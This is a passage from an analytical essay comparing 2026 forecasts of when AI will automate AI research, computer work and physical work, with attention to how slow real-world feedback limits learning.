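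A human competitor doesn't know what those customers will want either, so an AI product manager could match a human one without this information, but would need it to do much better. This suggests that markets limit how far AI can surpass people more than how soon it can replace them. Reed is writing about superintelligence, whereas Forethought's one-year guess is about work that people already do, so both could be right.

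Reed's remaining claim is that automated researchers couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. The evidence on transfer favours Forethought on this point. As Patel points out, the transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation, and developers worked out how to build reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming. Both groups found general methods without having to test them on the whole economy.

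But these examples are famous because they transferred, and many methods that worked on only one kind of problem are forgotten. They also spread mostly to tasks with plentiful data or quick results, so they don't show that an algorithm chosen for its speed on such tasks would work when results take months. Developers could test part of this inside a data centre by building a simulated business in which profits appear only after a simulated year, and running that year in a few minutes. The test would measure how well the algorithm handles delay, even if the simulated customers were unrealistic.

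Developers would still need to run some checks on real work. If they had to run four three-month checks and revise the algorithm after each, they would need a year, which is the same amount of time Forethought allows for automating most competitive industries. Some of that year could overlap with the explosion.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo,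 whose forecasts were the shortest in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. They had earlier forecast a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then extended the trend in several ways.

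| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the scenarios that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster AI companies' staff say they work | mid-2028 |

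All four methods measure research inside AI companies, not how long a system would have to wait for results from customers, patients or machines.

Kokotajlo addressed learning more directly in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the study of data-movement limits (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He expects AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away" fairly soon after AI research is automated, so that systems learn quickly from all kinds of experience. His prediction is close to Forethought's third step, but it concerns how much experience a system needs, not how long one piece of it takes.

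Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off such rapid progress in the next three years by improving its own software. He doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research when the supply of chips and real data barely grows. His median date for full automation is 2040. Because his stated doubt is about speeding up research, the 13 years between 2027 and 2040 shouldn't be read as an estimate of the delay from real-time learning. He is fairly optimistic about simple physical work and expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed in 2027.

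Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. Researchers can try a new training method and measure whether the resulting model predicts unseen text better, much as mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct.

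Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part is defining measures that AI can't game and building the data and environments for them. Patel replied with more tests, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. None of these tests requires slow feedback from the world, so they make the forecast for AI research more convincing than the forecast for every field. Patel also acknowledges that GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job. He expects that to change once AI research makes as much progress in one year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

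In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, they agree that clinical trials hold up new drugs, and suggest looking at computer simulation and at how regulators work for ways to make trials faster. Such reforms would mostly shorten recruitment and paperwork, not the time needed to follow up patients.

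They also disagree with Patel about how well AI research suits machines. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They think the gap between work that is easy to check and work that isn't is widening. They don't give a year for any of this.

Slow adoption may delay AI's training as well as its use. If Reed is right that AI has to learn by working in the economy, a hospital that takes five years to adopt a system also takes five years to start supplying it with experience. But recordings from a few willing hospitals might be enough to train it if Forethought is right.

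### Three dates that forecasts tend to merge

These forecasts refer to at least three events, each subject to different limits: AI doing AI research, AI doing most computer work, and AI doing most physical and social work.

| Event | Main causes of delay in learning |
|---|---|
| AI does AI research | experiments that take days or months to run, and results that need judgement |
| AI does most computer work | missing records, employers who won't share data, and slow responses from customers and colleagues |
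| AI does most physical and social work | all of these, plus practice on real machines, biological processes, rare failures, and trust that takes years to build |

One stage on the way to the first event is the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI that the leading company would keep even if keeping it meant dismissing all its human programmers. Code is easier to check than decisions about what to investigate, so AI could reach this stage well before it can replace researchers.

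AI research depends the least on the outside world. Forethought notes that AI companies can study every part of the work because it happens on their own computers, and they don't need anyone's permission to record it. They still have to wait for chips and experiments. A forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 can therefore be right even if automating every other job takes as long as pessimists expect.

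The link between the first event and the second is less certain. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, and the software explosion then takes one to two years. If most competitive industries need another year, as Forethought guesses, AI would learn most of their work between mid-2029 and mid-2030. That roughly agrees with Patel's date of 2030. It is at least a year and a half later than the date Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance, but they are forecasting AI that could automate all white-collar work, and Forethought's extra year includes the time to collect data on each job. This calculation gives no date if the software explosion never happens.

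Computer work also varies in how well a system could learn it from recordings. A system could learn to prepare accounts this way fairly quickly, since a person prepares many of them and errors often show up within weeks. Recordings would be less useful for learning to manage a sales team for three years. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This seems right for jobs that a system can learn only from one employer's records or by working alongside one person.

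The cameras in Forethought's example would not record the forces a plumber applies, so robots would have to learn those from their own practice or from machines that people control. The phone-packing fleet refined one task in a day, but proving that a robot very rarely fails takes much longer, and building the robots takes time too. Erdil's forecasts that robots will fold laundry in 2027 and that full automation will arrive around 2040 are therefore consistent.

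Patel's date of 2030 covers every field, including those where results take longest to appear. By 2030, a system might match the best human experts by using their records, before seeing any long-term results of its own. Showing that it has surpassed them could take much longer, as Amodei conceded about treatments for ageing. If an AI system took over a primary school in 2030 and ran it better than any human head teacher could, the five-year-olds who started that year would not turn 18 until 2043.
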